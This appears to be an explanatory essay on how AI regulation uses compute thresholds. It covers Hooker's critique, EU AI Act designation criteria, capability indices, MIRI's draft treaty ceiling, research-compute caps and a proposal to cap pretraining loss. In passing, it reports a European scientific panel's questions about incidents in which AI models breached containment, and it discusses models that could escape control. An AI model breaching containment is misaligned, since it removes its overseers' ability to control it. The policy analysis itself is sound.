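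Hooker and Transformer also disagree less than they seem to about present-day harms. Hooker objects that no model in use in July 2024 met the American threshold and only a handful met the European one. Much smaller models already produced toxic text and leaked private details memorised from their training data. Transformer agrees that compute thresholds are unsuited to problems such as racial bias and fake sexual images, and argues for other rules to address those. Hooker's complaint is therefore mainly about priorities. Governments have few technical staff, and she thinks they should say openly which future risks justify spending staff time on models that hardly exist yet.

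Hooker also objects that two models trained with the same amount of compute can pose different risks. If only one has had safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, it will be less dangerous than the other. That is true, but exempting the safer model would be unwise. As Ansari points out in his September 2026 survey, people who fine-tune a model can remove its safeguards. The underlying ability remains, and a first filter is supposed to find models with that ability before anyone relies on their safeguards.

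### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

A threshold based on science would require knowing roughly how much compute gives a model a dangerous ability, and Hooker argues that nobody knows this. The scaling laws described earlier predict a model's loss, but regulators want to know whether the model can do something dangerous, such as find a flaw in a bank's software.

The two can come apart for a simple reason. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get every step right. If the chance of success at each step is p, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is

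p^20

The model succeeds about 12 percent of the time when p is 0.90, 36 percent when it is 0.95, and 82 percent when it is 0.99. Steady improvement on individual steps takes the model from usually failing the task to usually succeeding. This is only an illustration, but it shows why a smooth loss curve may give little warning of a practical ability. To predict when the ability will arrive, a researcher would need to know how many steps the task has and how p changes with compute for that kind of step.

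Hooker also gives statistical reasons for doubt. Each data point in a scaling study requires training a whole model, which is expensive, so researchers often fit their curves to fewer than 100 points. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing some of the results, even for loss. Regulators also want forecasts years ahead, across several orders of magnitude, where small errors in a fitted curve grow largest. She acknowledges that performance at writing code has followed a fairly predictable curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, though other skills have improved erratically.

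This part of her case is strong, but it is a weaker objection to using compute as a first filter than to other uses. A regulator who treats 10^26 as the point where danger begins needs a forecast, and no reliable one exists. Transformer's plan doesn't require knowing where danger begins, because the aim is to test models that lie beyond past experience. Unpredictability is a reason to test those models, and also a reason for caution about models below the threshold, since nobody can promise that they are safe.

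### How loosely the laws define the count

Hooker acknowledges that counting operations has advantages, since the total does not depend on the brand of chip and a cloud company could estimate it. She objects that the laws of 2023 and 2024 left out details that could change the total, such as how to count a model made of several parts or one that uses low-precision arithmetic. She quotes Goodhart's law and warns that an underspecified threshold could become "decorative".

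Her clearest example is the lower threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110, which applied only if most of the training data were biological sequences. A developer could move to the general threshold by keeping the biological share just under half. If the developer did this by adding other text rather than removing sequences, the model might learn just as much biology.

Hooker names two models, Galactica-120B and a version of Llama adapted for molecules, that could handle biological sequences although such data did not dominate their training. The loophole was therefore technically possible, but Hooker gives no case of a developer altering a model to get under a threshold, which is unsurprising because the rules were so new when she wrote the essay. Meta released Galactica in 2022, a year before the order existed, so it can't have designed the model to avoid it.

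The loose definitions are also the easiest of her five complaints to fix, at least in principle. A legislature or agency can specify which operations count, but it can't stop algorithms from improving or make abilities easier to forecast.

### Where the numbers came from

Hooker says that none of the policies explains why it uses 10^25 or 10^26. The laws themselves give no reason, but the European Commission gave one elsewhere. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a Cohere policy paper based on her essay, quotes a Commission document saying that the capabilities of models above the threshold "are not yet well enough understood". According to Cohere, the threshold roughly matched the compute used for the most advanced models at the time.

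The Commission's rationale was to put the threshold near the limit of experience. Hooker thinks a threshold should instead mark the point where researchers expect a particular danger to increase, and she would have governments invite technical reports from a range of experts before setting one. But she also argues that nobody can predict such points, so her standard may be impossible to meet. A regulator who accepted it would have to wait for better science or give up fixed thresholds, and the second option is close to what she recommends.

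The biological threshold partly supports her suspicion that legislators guessed. The protein model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it sixfold by the time of her essay, and several others were within a factor of ten of it. Hooker saw no sign that these models were much more dangerous than earlier ones, so the number may have been too low. But her judgement is also partly a guess, because she does not report any test of their dangers.

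Hooker was right that early numbers would be hard to dislodge. She cites the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who said that the figure in the executive order had huge "signaling power". California and New York both adopted 10^26 after the order was no longer in force. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November 2026 Sacks again attacked the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's proposal, saying it was about one-hundredth of the compute used for leading models. He assumes the threshold is meant to identify frontier models. Someone worried about how cheap a dangerous model might become could reasonably want 10^25 because it is well below the frontier.

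### Birth weights, blood alcohol and compute

Hooker argues that fixed limits work when the quantity they measure is stable and well understood. Doctors use a set birth weight to decide which babies need extra care, and governments set a blood-alcohol limit for drivers. Birth weights follow a bell-shaped, or normal, distribution, with most babies near the average. That distribution will hardly change in ten years, so a limit that identifies unusually small babies now will still do so then.

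Hooker plots the training compute of models classed as notable by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Most use relatively little compute, and a few use so much that she has to draw the chart on a logarithmic scale. Biological models and models for writing code generally need less compute than general language models. Models that serve many languages need more, because the languages compete for the same capacity. A single threshold may therefore penalise a developer for covering more languages, which particularly concerns Hooker, whose lab built multilingual models.

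The uneven distribution matters less than Hooker suggests. Blood alcohol among drivers is not bell-shaped either, since most drivers have drunk nothing. The drink-driving limit works because a given concentration of alcohol impairs people about as much today as it did twenty years ago. Cohere's paper explains this better than the essay does, saying that fixed thresholds succeed in medicine and aviation where the measure has a clear, well-evidenced and direct relationship with the harm.

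Compute has no such steady relationship with capability. At the rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, developers can do with a given amount of compute what took about six times as much two years before. Increasingly capable models can therefore fall below a fixed compute threshold, much as drivers could get drunker within the limit if a drink-driving law counted glasses of wine while the wine became six times stronger.

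Developers are also using more compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. It also forecasts that the number added each year will rise.

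A fixed threshold therefore becomes less accurate over time, because more models cross it each year, including many that are no longer exceptional, while the models just below it become more capable. This is Hooker's most durable objection, and defenders of thresholds largely accept it. Heim and Koessler recommended frequent reviews for much the same reason. They differ from Hooker over whether officials can be trusted to keep revising the number or whether the law should adjust it automatically, as she prefers.

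Experience since 2024 supports Hooker on that point. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law but has left it at 10^25, which suggests that a threshold may remain unchanged for years even when officials can revise it at any time.

### How others have used the argument

Cohere turned the essay into advice for policymakers within the month, and CyberScoop took the debate to a cybersecurity audience in a podcast episode, *Sara Hooker on compute thresholds for AI; CrowdStrike breaks the internet*. Newsom made a similar complaint in his veto message that September. Transformer linked the turn against thresholds to "certain academics" without naming them. Hooker plausibly influenced the veto, but the similarity of the arguments doesn't establish that she did.

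Some writers who cite Hooker still defend thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos cite her essay when they call compute thresholds a simple "albeit imprecise" solution, and then propose ways to close the loopholes. Heim and Koessler think the argument over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds is "misguided", because a regulator can use both.

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) used compute thresholds as an example of a question on which AI researchers lack a consensus and ought to seek one. He identified three positions in the literature, which were to favour well-designed compute thresholds, to avoid them, or to combine compute with measures more closely tied to risk. He put Hooker among those who would avoid thresholds, but her proposal keeps compute as part of a broader score, which is closer to the combined approach. Ansari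 (2026) used another of her points, that developers can improve a model after training, to argue for rules on how companies run models as well as how they train them.

Hooker left Cohere in 2025 and founded Adaption Labs with Sudip Roy, a former colleague, betting that AI progress will depend less on larger models. By February 2026 the company had raised $50 million to build systems that use less computing power and adapt to each task without costly retraining (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million for her AI*). In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she repeated the Falcon and BLOOM comparisons and argued that future progress would come less from adding parameters than from better data, computation at the time of use, and better ways for people to work with AI. She now has a financial stake in that view, which she did not have in the same form when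 she wrote about thresholds.

She also told Kahn that "most labs won't quadruple the size of their model each year" because current designs are reaching saturation. Ansari reports that training compute doubles every six months, which is the same as quadrupling every year. Hooker's prediction is about model size, so even if she is right, training compute could keep growing for a while as developers train models of the same size for longer. But if compute levelled off too, new models could become more capable without getting any closer to a threshold.

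## Hooker's alternative: a moving cut-off and an index of several measures

Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with a cut-off that moves each year as models change, and replacing the count of operations with an index, a single score that combines compute with tests of what a model can do. A government could adopt either change alone. It could keep counting operations but examine only the top tenth of models by compute, or it could score models on an index and keep the cut-off fixed for years.

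### A cut-off that moves each year

Hooker suggests that regulators use annual reports from developers to rank models, then concentrate on the top 5 to 10 percent.

Hooker expects a moving cut-off to bring models already in use under scrutiny, whereas the thresholds of 2023 and 2024 applied mainly to models nobody had built yet. It would also give the new government safety institutes, some of which have little technical expertise, a steady supply of models to learn from.

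Governments already use some cut-offs that adjust automatically. The EU counts people as at risk of poverty if their disposable income, adjusted for household size, is below 60 percent of the median. If the median rises from €20,000 to €22,000, the poverty line rises from €12,000 to €13,200 without a vote. In the United States, some consumer-credit rules exempt loans above a certain amount, which officials adjust every year in line with a consumer price index. Hooker also mentions banking-crisis warning signs that compare a country's total credit with the size of its economy.

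These precedents support automatic adjustment, but none of them works like a percentile. The share of people below 60 percent of median income can rise or fall, and could be zero in a very equal country, whereas a top-10-percent rule always covers a tenth of models. If every model released in a year were harmless, regulators would still have to examine a tenth of them, and if half were dangerous, most of the dangerous ones would go unexamined. A cut-off at some fraction of the leading model's score would be closer to the poverty line. Heim and Koessler considered a rule of that kind, with the threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run.

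Hooker would also compare each model only with others of its kind. She borrows the idea from forecasters, who would estimate the reading time of a history textbook from that of other history textbooks, rather than books in general. Regulators might rank general-purpose models and specialised biological models separately, so that a biological model could stand out even if it used far less compute than a chatbot. But a group can be too small for a percentile to make sense, because the top 10 percent of, for example, eight protein models is less than one model.

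### Several measures in one score

Hooker points to the Soviet Union's five-year plans to explain why one measure isn't enough. The plans set targets for how much factories produced. Output grew, but many of the goods were so poor that people threw them away.

Hooker's index would include compute, counted under clearer rules than the present ones, and benchmarks for the specific dangers that worry a government. If officials fear biological weapons, for instance, the index would include a test of knowledge useful for making them. She would add a measure of general performance, such as a ranking based on the quality of a model's answers to open-ended questions. The government could change the mix as its concerns changed. Hooker gives no weights or formula, so a regulator would still have to turn her outline into a rule.

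Cohere's policy paper makes similar recommendations. Policymakers should replace static thresholds with dynamic ones, perhaps by selecting models in the upper percentiles on regularly updated benchmarks, with separate cut-offs for different types of model. They should also consider criteria besides compute, such as where people will use a model, how many people it may affect and what kinds of harm it could do. Where laws still use operation counts, industry-wide standards should specify how to count operations for every stage of training and for designs such as mixtures of experts.

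Cohere's list of criteria is broader than Hooker's, but some are hard to put into a ranking. For example, a developer may not know who will use a model until after its release. Cohere's tests also include safety benchmarks. A high score on those usually means a safer model, so a regulator would have to reverse the scale before adding those scores to a measure of risk.

### A worked example

The six models in this example are invented. Suppose that 30 models enter the ranking one year, so that the top 10 percent is three models, and that none of the other 24 comes close to the top. Each measure runs from 0 to 100. Training compute varies so widely that the example scores it on a logarithmic scale, with 0 for 10^22 operations and 100 for 10^27:

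compute score = 20 × (log₁₀ of training compute − 22)

The biology score comes from a test of knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen, and the general score from a broad set of tasks. A regulator worried mainly about biological weapons might choose these weights:

index = 0.2 × compute + 0.5 × biology + 0.3 × general ability

The last column of the table swaps the weights of compute and biology, so that compute counts for 0.5 and biology for 0.2.

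| Invented model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute score | Biology | General ability | Index with biology at 0.5 | Index with compute at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, general | 10^27 | 100 | 70 | 90 | **82.0** | **91.0** |
| B, general | 3 × 10^26 | 90 | 55 | 85 | **71.0** | **81.5** |
| C, general | 10^26 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 65.0 | **74.0** |
| D, distilled | 3 × 10^24 | 50 | 80 | 80 | **74.0** | 65.0 |
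| E, general | 2 × 10^25 | 66 | 45 | 70 | 56.7 | 63.0 |
| F, protein model | 10^24 | 40 | 90 | 10 | 56.0 | 41.0 |

Bold figures mark the top three. Model D learned from the outputs of a stronger model, and its own training took less than a third of the European threshold of 10^25 operations. A fixed threshold at that level would select A, B, C and E but not D. With biology weighted at 0.5, D scores 10 + 40 + 24 = 74 and comes second, so the regulator examines it.

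With the weights swapped, D falls to fourth place and C moves into the top three, although none of the models has changed. If the weight on general ability stays at 0.3, D drops out of the top three once the weight on compute passes 0.35, and reasonable officials could easily disagree by that much.

Model F has the highest biology score but ranks last with either set of weights, because its low scores on the other measures lower its average. This is the best argument for Hooker's separate groups, since F might well rank first among biological models. A regulator could also examine any model above a certain biology score, whatever its total.

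The example includes only the compute used in D's own training run, but more may count under the law. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, the European Commission's guidelines also include the compute used to create the original model when deciding whether a distilled version is general-purpose.

### What the EU can do about a model below the threshold

EU law already allows for something like Hooker's index. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, regulators can use benchmarks and other technical tools to judge whether a model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The legal standard therefore moves as models improve, even though the compute figure above which a model is presumed to meet it has stayed at 10^25.

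The Commission can also designate a model itself, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences
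- benchmark results, autonomy, and the tools the model has access to
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

The Annex covers nearly everything in Hooker's index and adds a model's reach, but it doesn't weight the criteria or combine them into a total score. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, and a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, also on the AI Act Service Desk, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

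The Commission could therefore designate a model like D without first deciding how much biology should count compared with compute. But someone would have to notice D first, whereas a ranking based on compulsory reports would identify it automatically. The developer would also struggle to predict the decision, because two officials could apply the same seven criteria and reach different conclusions.

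As of early December 2026, no designation under Annex XIII is public. According to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, though trade secrets may limit what appears there. The Commission may have designated a model without publishing the decision, but that seems unlikely.

The Commission has had little time to develop a practice of designating models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. The scientists who can issue alerts took up their posts only in June. The European Commission's notice of their 23 November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds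 second regular meeting*, mentions questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment, but does not mention any designation.

The criteria have not been amended since the Act's adoption either, according to Holistic AI's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the Annex checked against the official version. Work on them also seems to have lost priority. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal Commission note that kept a review of the compute threshold on the year's agenda but moved the systemic-risk criteria lower.

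### Two ways to put many tests on one scale

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out a fairly complete design for an index but doesn't commit the Commission to adopting it. Its worked version combines four public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), MATH level 5 (difficult mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

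Hobbhahn and colleagues derive the weights from data using principal component analysis. They collect scores for more than 30 models and put the four benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its spread. Then they find the weighted sum on which the models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so they interpret this sum as general capability. When benchmark scores are written as fractions between 0 and 1, the weights are 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. A model's overall score is the weighted sum minus 5.25.

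The cut-off would be the score of a reference model chosen by the authority. In the example given, the reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. A model with equal results on all four tests would need about 61 percent on each to match that score.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months, which shows how much upkeep an index needs. They thought that by May 2025, before the study came out, HumanEval might already have become too easy to distinguish leading models. As the cut-off rises, some older models would also fall below it and lose their status without becoming any less capable.

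The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, addresses a different problem. Old and new models have rarely taken the same tests, and a test hard enough for one is often useless for the other. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

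expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. With a slope of 2, the expected score is σ(1), or about 73 percent, for a model half a unit above the benchmark and about 27 percent for a model half a unit below it.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to make the formula match those scores as closely as possible. The method can compare two models that have no test in common because other models' results link the tests they took. Since the formula depends only on differences, the researchers had to choose a zero point, and they used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy reasoning test. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o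 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The published index uses the same method with different units.

The method could supply the general-performance part of Hooker's index, but it doesn't measure danger. A single score also doesn't show specialisation, so a model with an ordinary overall score could be exceptionally good at biology. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

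A fixed cut-off on an index also goes out of date. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, so a cut-off set at the best model's score would be about that far below the leaders a year later. A percentile cut-off would rise as models improved, but it would have to separate models with nearly equal scores. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is less than five months of progress at that rate. A small measurement error could decide which of them had to be examined.

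### Who may change the number

A law can let officials change its threshold instead of adjusting it automatically. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. The same power allows it to add benchmarks and indicators, so without a new law it could introduce an index like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues designed. The Commission's guidance mentions both changing the threshold's value and introducing additional thresholds.

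It is less clear whether the Commission could replace 10^25 with "the top 10 percent". The Article lets it amend thresholds, but a percentile of an index is arguably a different kind of test. A cut-off tied to a reference model would be easier to defend, because the Act already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

California's SB 53 gives officials much less power, since the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. The department would also have trouble recommending Hooker's percentile, which does worse than a count of operations on all three of the law's criteria: advance notice to developers, simplicity and ease of outside checking.

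### Objections and replies

The invented example shows how much the index depends on its weights. Principal component analysis can set them without officials having to choose, but it gives weight to whatever distinguishes models from one another, which may not be what makes them dangerous. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' simplified version, all four benchmarks received a weight of almost exactly 0.25. They suggest that the authority could set the weights instead, perhaps with expert advice. That seems more honest for an index of risk, because deciding whether biological weapons matter more than cyberattacks is a political judgement. Publishing the weights would also make governments say openly which risks concern them, as Hooker wants.

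Good tests of those risks may not exist yet. The Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* describes safety benchmarks as still in development, though it proposes using them together with measures of capability. (Whether developers could game an index as easily as a compute threshold is a separate question, taken up later.)

Developers also need to know their duties before they start training, and a percentile cut-off makes this difficult. The developer of D could estimate its compute in advance but not its biology score, and D's rank would depend on 29 other models, some of them secret. One answer is to use last year's cut-off score as this year's threshold. In the example, the third-placed model scored 71, so any model scoring 71 or more the following year would need examination. Developers would then know the threshold in advance, although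 more than a tenth of models would probably reach it because models keep improving.

They would still have to guess their own scores. A regulator could avoid this by using compute to decide who must give notice and protect a model during training, and the index to decide who has further duties once the model exists. That would combine Hooker's proposal with the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. The regulator would still learn about D only after training, because D's low compute would keep it out of the first stage.

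The hardest practical question is who has to report. A percentile cut-off guarantees scrutiny for a share of models each year, although Hooker writes that it would guarantee a number. The top 10 percent would be three models if 30 were reported and 300 if 3,000 were. Sites such as Hugging Face host far more than 3,000 models, most of them small variations on others, and no regulator could examine a tenth of them. If only the largest companies report, the top tenth may be one or two models, and the rest of the leading models will escape scrutiny.

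Compulsory reporting would also burden the universities and small companies that compute thresholds were meant to spare, since their models would have to take the tests to show that they rank near the bottom. Hobbhahn and colleagues would reduce this burden by testing in stages. In their example, a model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. Models that pass take science and mathematics tests, and only those that do well enough on these take the expensive tests of how well they work as software agents. They also suggest shortening or leaving out any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days.

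Their reference model lets each developer compare its own score with a published one, so nobody has to rank all the models in the world. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) take a similar approach to reach, proposing that only providers above certain reporting thresholds should have to submit figures on use. A regulator who still wanted a percentile could require reports only from developers above a low compute threshold, such as the 10^23 operations in the Commission's guidelines. That ranking would include Models D and F but not most of the small models on public sites.

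## Hard ceilings on AI development and the choice of what to cap

An index or a moving cut-off would change which models regulators examine, but developers could still train whatever they liked. Some researchers think that is too weak, because they expect that a capable enough model would be impossible to control once it existed. They want governments to forbid training beyond a certain point. Miotti proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of compute in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Two years later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superhuman AI, published a draft agreement of fifteen articles.

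### Why forbid training instead of asking for reports

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every mental task) until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

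A model's behaviour emerges from training rather than being written line by line, and nobody can reliably tell how a model will act in a new situation. Nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous ability, either. Hooker made the same point to argue that fixed thresholds lack a scientific basis, whereas Scher and colleagues conclude that the threshold should be very low.

A report is useful only if there is time to act on it. If a finished model can already speed up the research that leads to its successor, or if nobody can contain it, evaluating it after training is too late. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also describes the race to superintelligence as a coordination problem. Nobody wants a superhuman machine that goes rogue, but more capable AI brings benefits, so a company that stops alone gives those up while its rivals carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United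 States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

The case for a ceiling depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether tests would give enough warning. A ceiling that blocks a safe model loses all of that model's benefits, whereas a threshold that triggers testing adds only the cost of an evaluation. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would sacrifice useful AI, hurt financial markets and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not exist. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely, or who trusts evaluations to reveal danger in time, has little reason to go beyond requiring reports and safeguards.

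### The ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that applied these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10^22 FLOP but within those limits | Report in advance, with code and data; approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved methods only |
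| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |

The ceiling for new models is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the agreement would have forbidden both. In a separate explanation of its numbers, MIRI estimates that a training run at the limit costs around a million dollars. It deliberately set the limit well below the leading models of the time, even though it does not consider them dangerous in the relevant sense. It compares this to braking while driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

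People could keep using existing models. The lower limit on further training stops developers from indefinitely improving a model that predates the agreement, perhaps one trained with 10^26 operations. Officials could also allow larger runs for safe purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

MIRI would rather have limited capabilities directly, but it chose compute because developers can count it in advance. As with other compute thresholds, the same limit would therefore allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, slightly faster than the rate cited earlier. A capability that takes 10^24 operations today would then take about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 10^22 after a little more than four, when training a model to reach it would no longer need approval.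 The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total, outside monitored facilities. Running at full speed, those chips need two years to perform 10^24 operations but only about a week to perform 10^22.

So the limits would have to fall. The agreement's technical body could propose changes, and its Director-General could make an urgent change immediately. That change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of only the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

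Even a willing council could not keep lowering the compute limits indefinitely, because the limits would eventually cover consumer computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that would make general AI more capable, so that the limits need not fall as far. They concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that capability depends on methods as well as compute, so companies could get around a compute limit by improving their methods. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

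The research ban looks much harder to enforce than the limit on compute, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, while a researcher can work out a better method on paper. Scher and colleagues reply that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, which is few enough that governments could interview them and whistleblowers could watch them.

### Why a ceiling gives a stronger motive for gaming

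A developer has a reason to game a rule if doing so costs less than obeying it. Suppose the reports and evaluations required above a compute threshold cost $5 million, and a more capable model would earn $1 billion (both figures are invented). Under a reporting duty, the developer would spend at most $5 million on gaming the compute count, because it could comply for that amount and still train the model. A hard ceiling removes that option, so the developer could spend anything up to $1 billion on avoiding the ceiling and still profit.

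If every company must stop at the same amount of compute, each can pull ahead only through something the ceiling leaves out. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for limits below current levels, since it made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. But the treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships and not of cruisers, which only had to stay within 10,000 tons each. So navies competed to build cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons, until Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in 1930 to limit total cruiser tonnage as well.

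MIRI's draft agreement closes some obvious loopholes by counting fine-tuning and later stages of training toward its limit. It does not similarly limit inference compute, the operations a model performs in use, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that gains from inference compute could weaken the agreement.

### Limiting the share of compute that goes into research

Rationing the chips used for research is a milder alternative to banning the research. New training methods usually come from experiments, and large experiments need a lot of compute.

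The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, made such a proposal in August 2026 in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Under the proposal, companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety work, leaving 5 percent for everything else, including training new models. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety work, so anyone who passed off capability research as safety research would be giving it to competitors. Outside auditors would check how companies used their chips.

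However, a limit on the share of compute used for research still lets the amount grow. A company that triples its chips and stays at 5 percent also triples its research compute. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure capabilities, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the percentages accordingly.

Companies could also relabel research as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that would still slow progress if companies adjusted or reframed their work to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would leave no compute free for safety work.

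SB 27, the California bill from State Senator Josh Becker, would turn the idea into law. It covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. From 1 April 2027, such a company could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. After finishing a model, it would also have to wait a set period before using the model to help build better ones, though it could still sell access to the model during that time. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

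Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, but their main objection in *Analyzing SB 27* is to a compute threshold in the bill. The bill's two limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. Suppose companies had to wait nine months before using a larger model for research. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of 2.3 in nine months. A company whose nine-month-old model took 2 × 10^25 operations could then match it with a new model trained with about 9 × 10^24, and could use the new one for research at once. The wait, meant to keep companies nine months behind their own best models, would achieve much less. Models of that size may not be far from the frontier, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models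 took fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them far fewer.

The same exemption could free a company from the law altogether, because only research spending on models above 10^25 counts towards the $1 billion. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. They also object that each developer may choose how to measure its operations, which lets a company with several kinds of chips pick the method and assign the chips so that its research share looks as small as possible. Independent checks on the figures would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Even so, they think the bill could, quite optimistically, slow AI development by about a year.

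### Pachocki's case for limiting loss

Compute is an input to a model, and a limit on it misses any progress that comes from using the input better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 to limit something nearer the output, namely pretraining loss, a model's prediction error at the end of pretraining. For each token, let p be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

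loss = average of −ln(p)

Perplexity, the term in Pachocki's title, is e raised to the power of the loss, so a lower loss means lower perplexity. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model with a loss of 0.99 typically gives the right token a probability of 37 percent, and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability is about 50 percent.

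Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what looks like specialised skill in modern AI comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge amount of data, and that other methods mostly make use of the resulting intelligence. If so, prediction error is a natural quantity for companies to compare and for shared safety standards to use. Pachocki considered it worthwhile to publish OpenAI's figures, even though doing so gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress.

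Pachocki's ceiling is meant to rise in stages. Developers would commit to common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

He named four difficulties himself, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss each of them in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project. One is that figures from different companies are hard to compare. For example, OpenAI used text from its own codebase, which other companies do not have (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Larsen and colleagues think a neutral body could fairly easily prepare a shared test.

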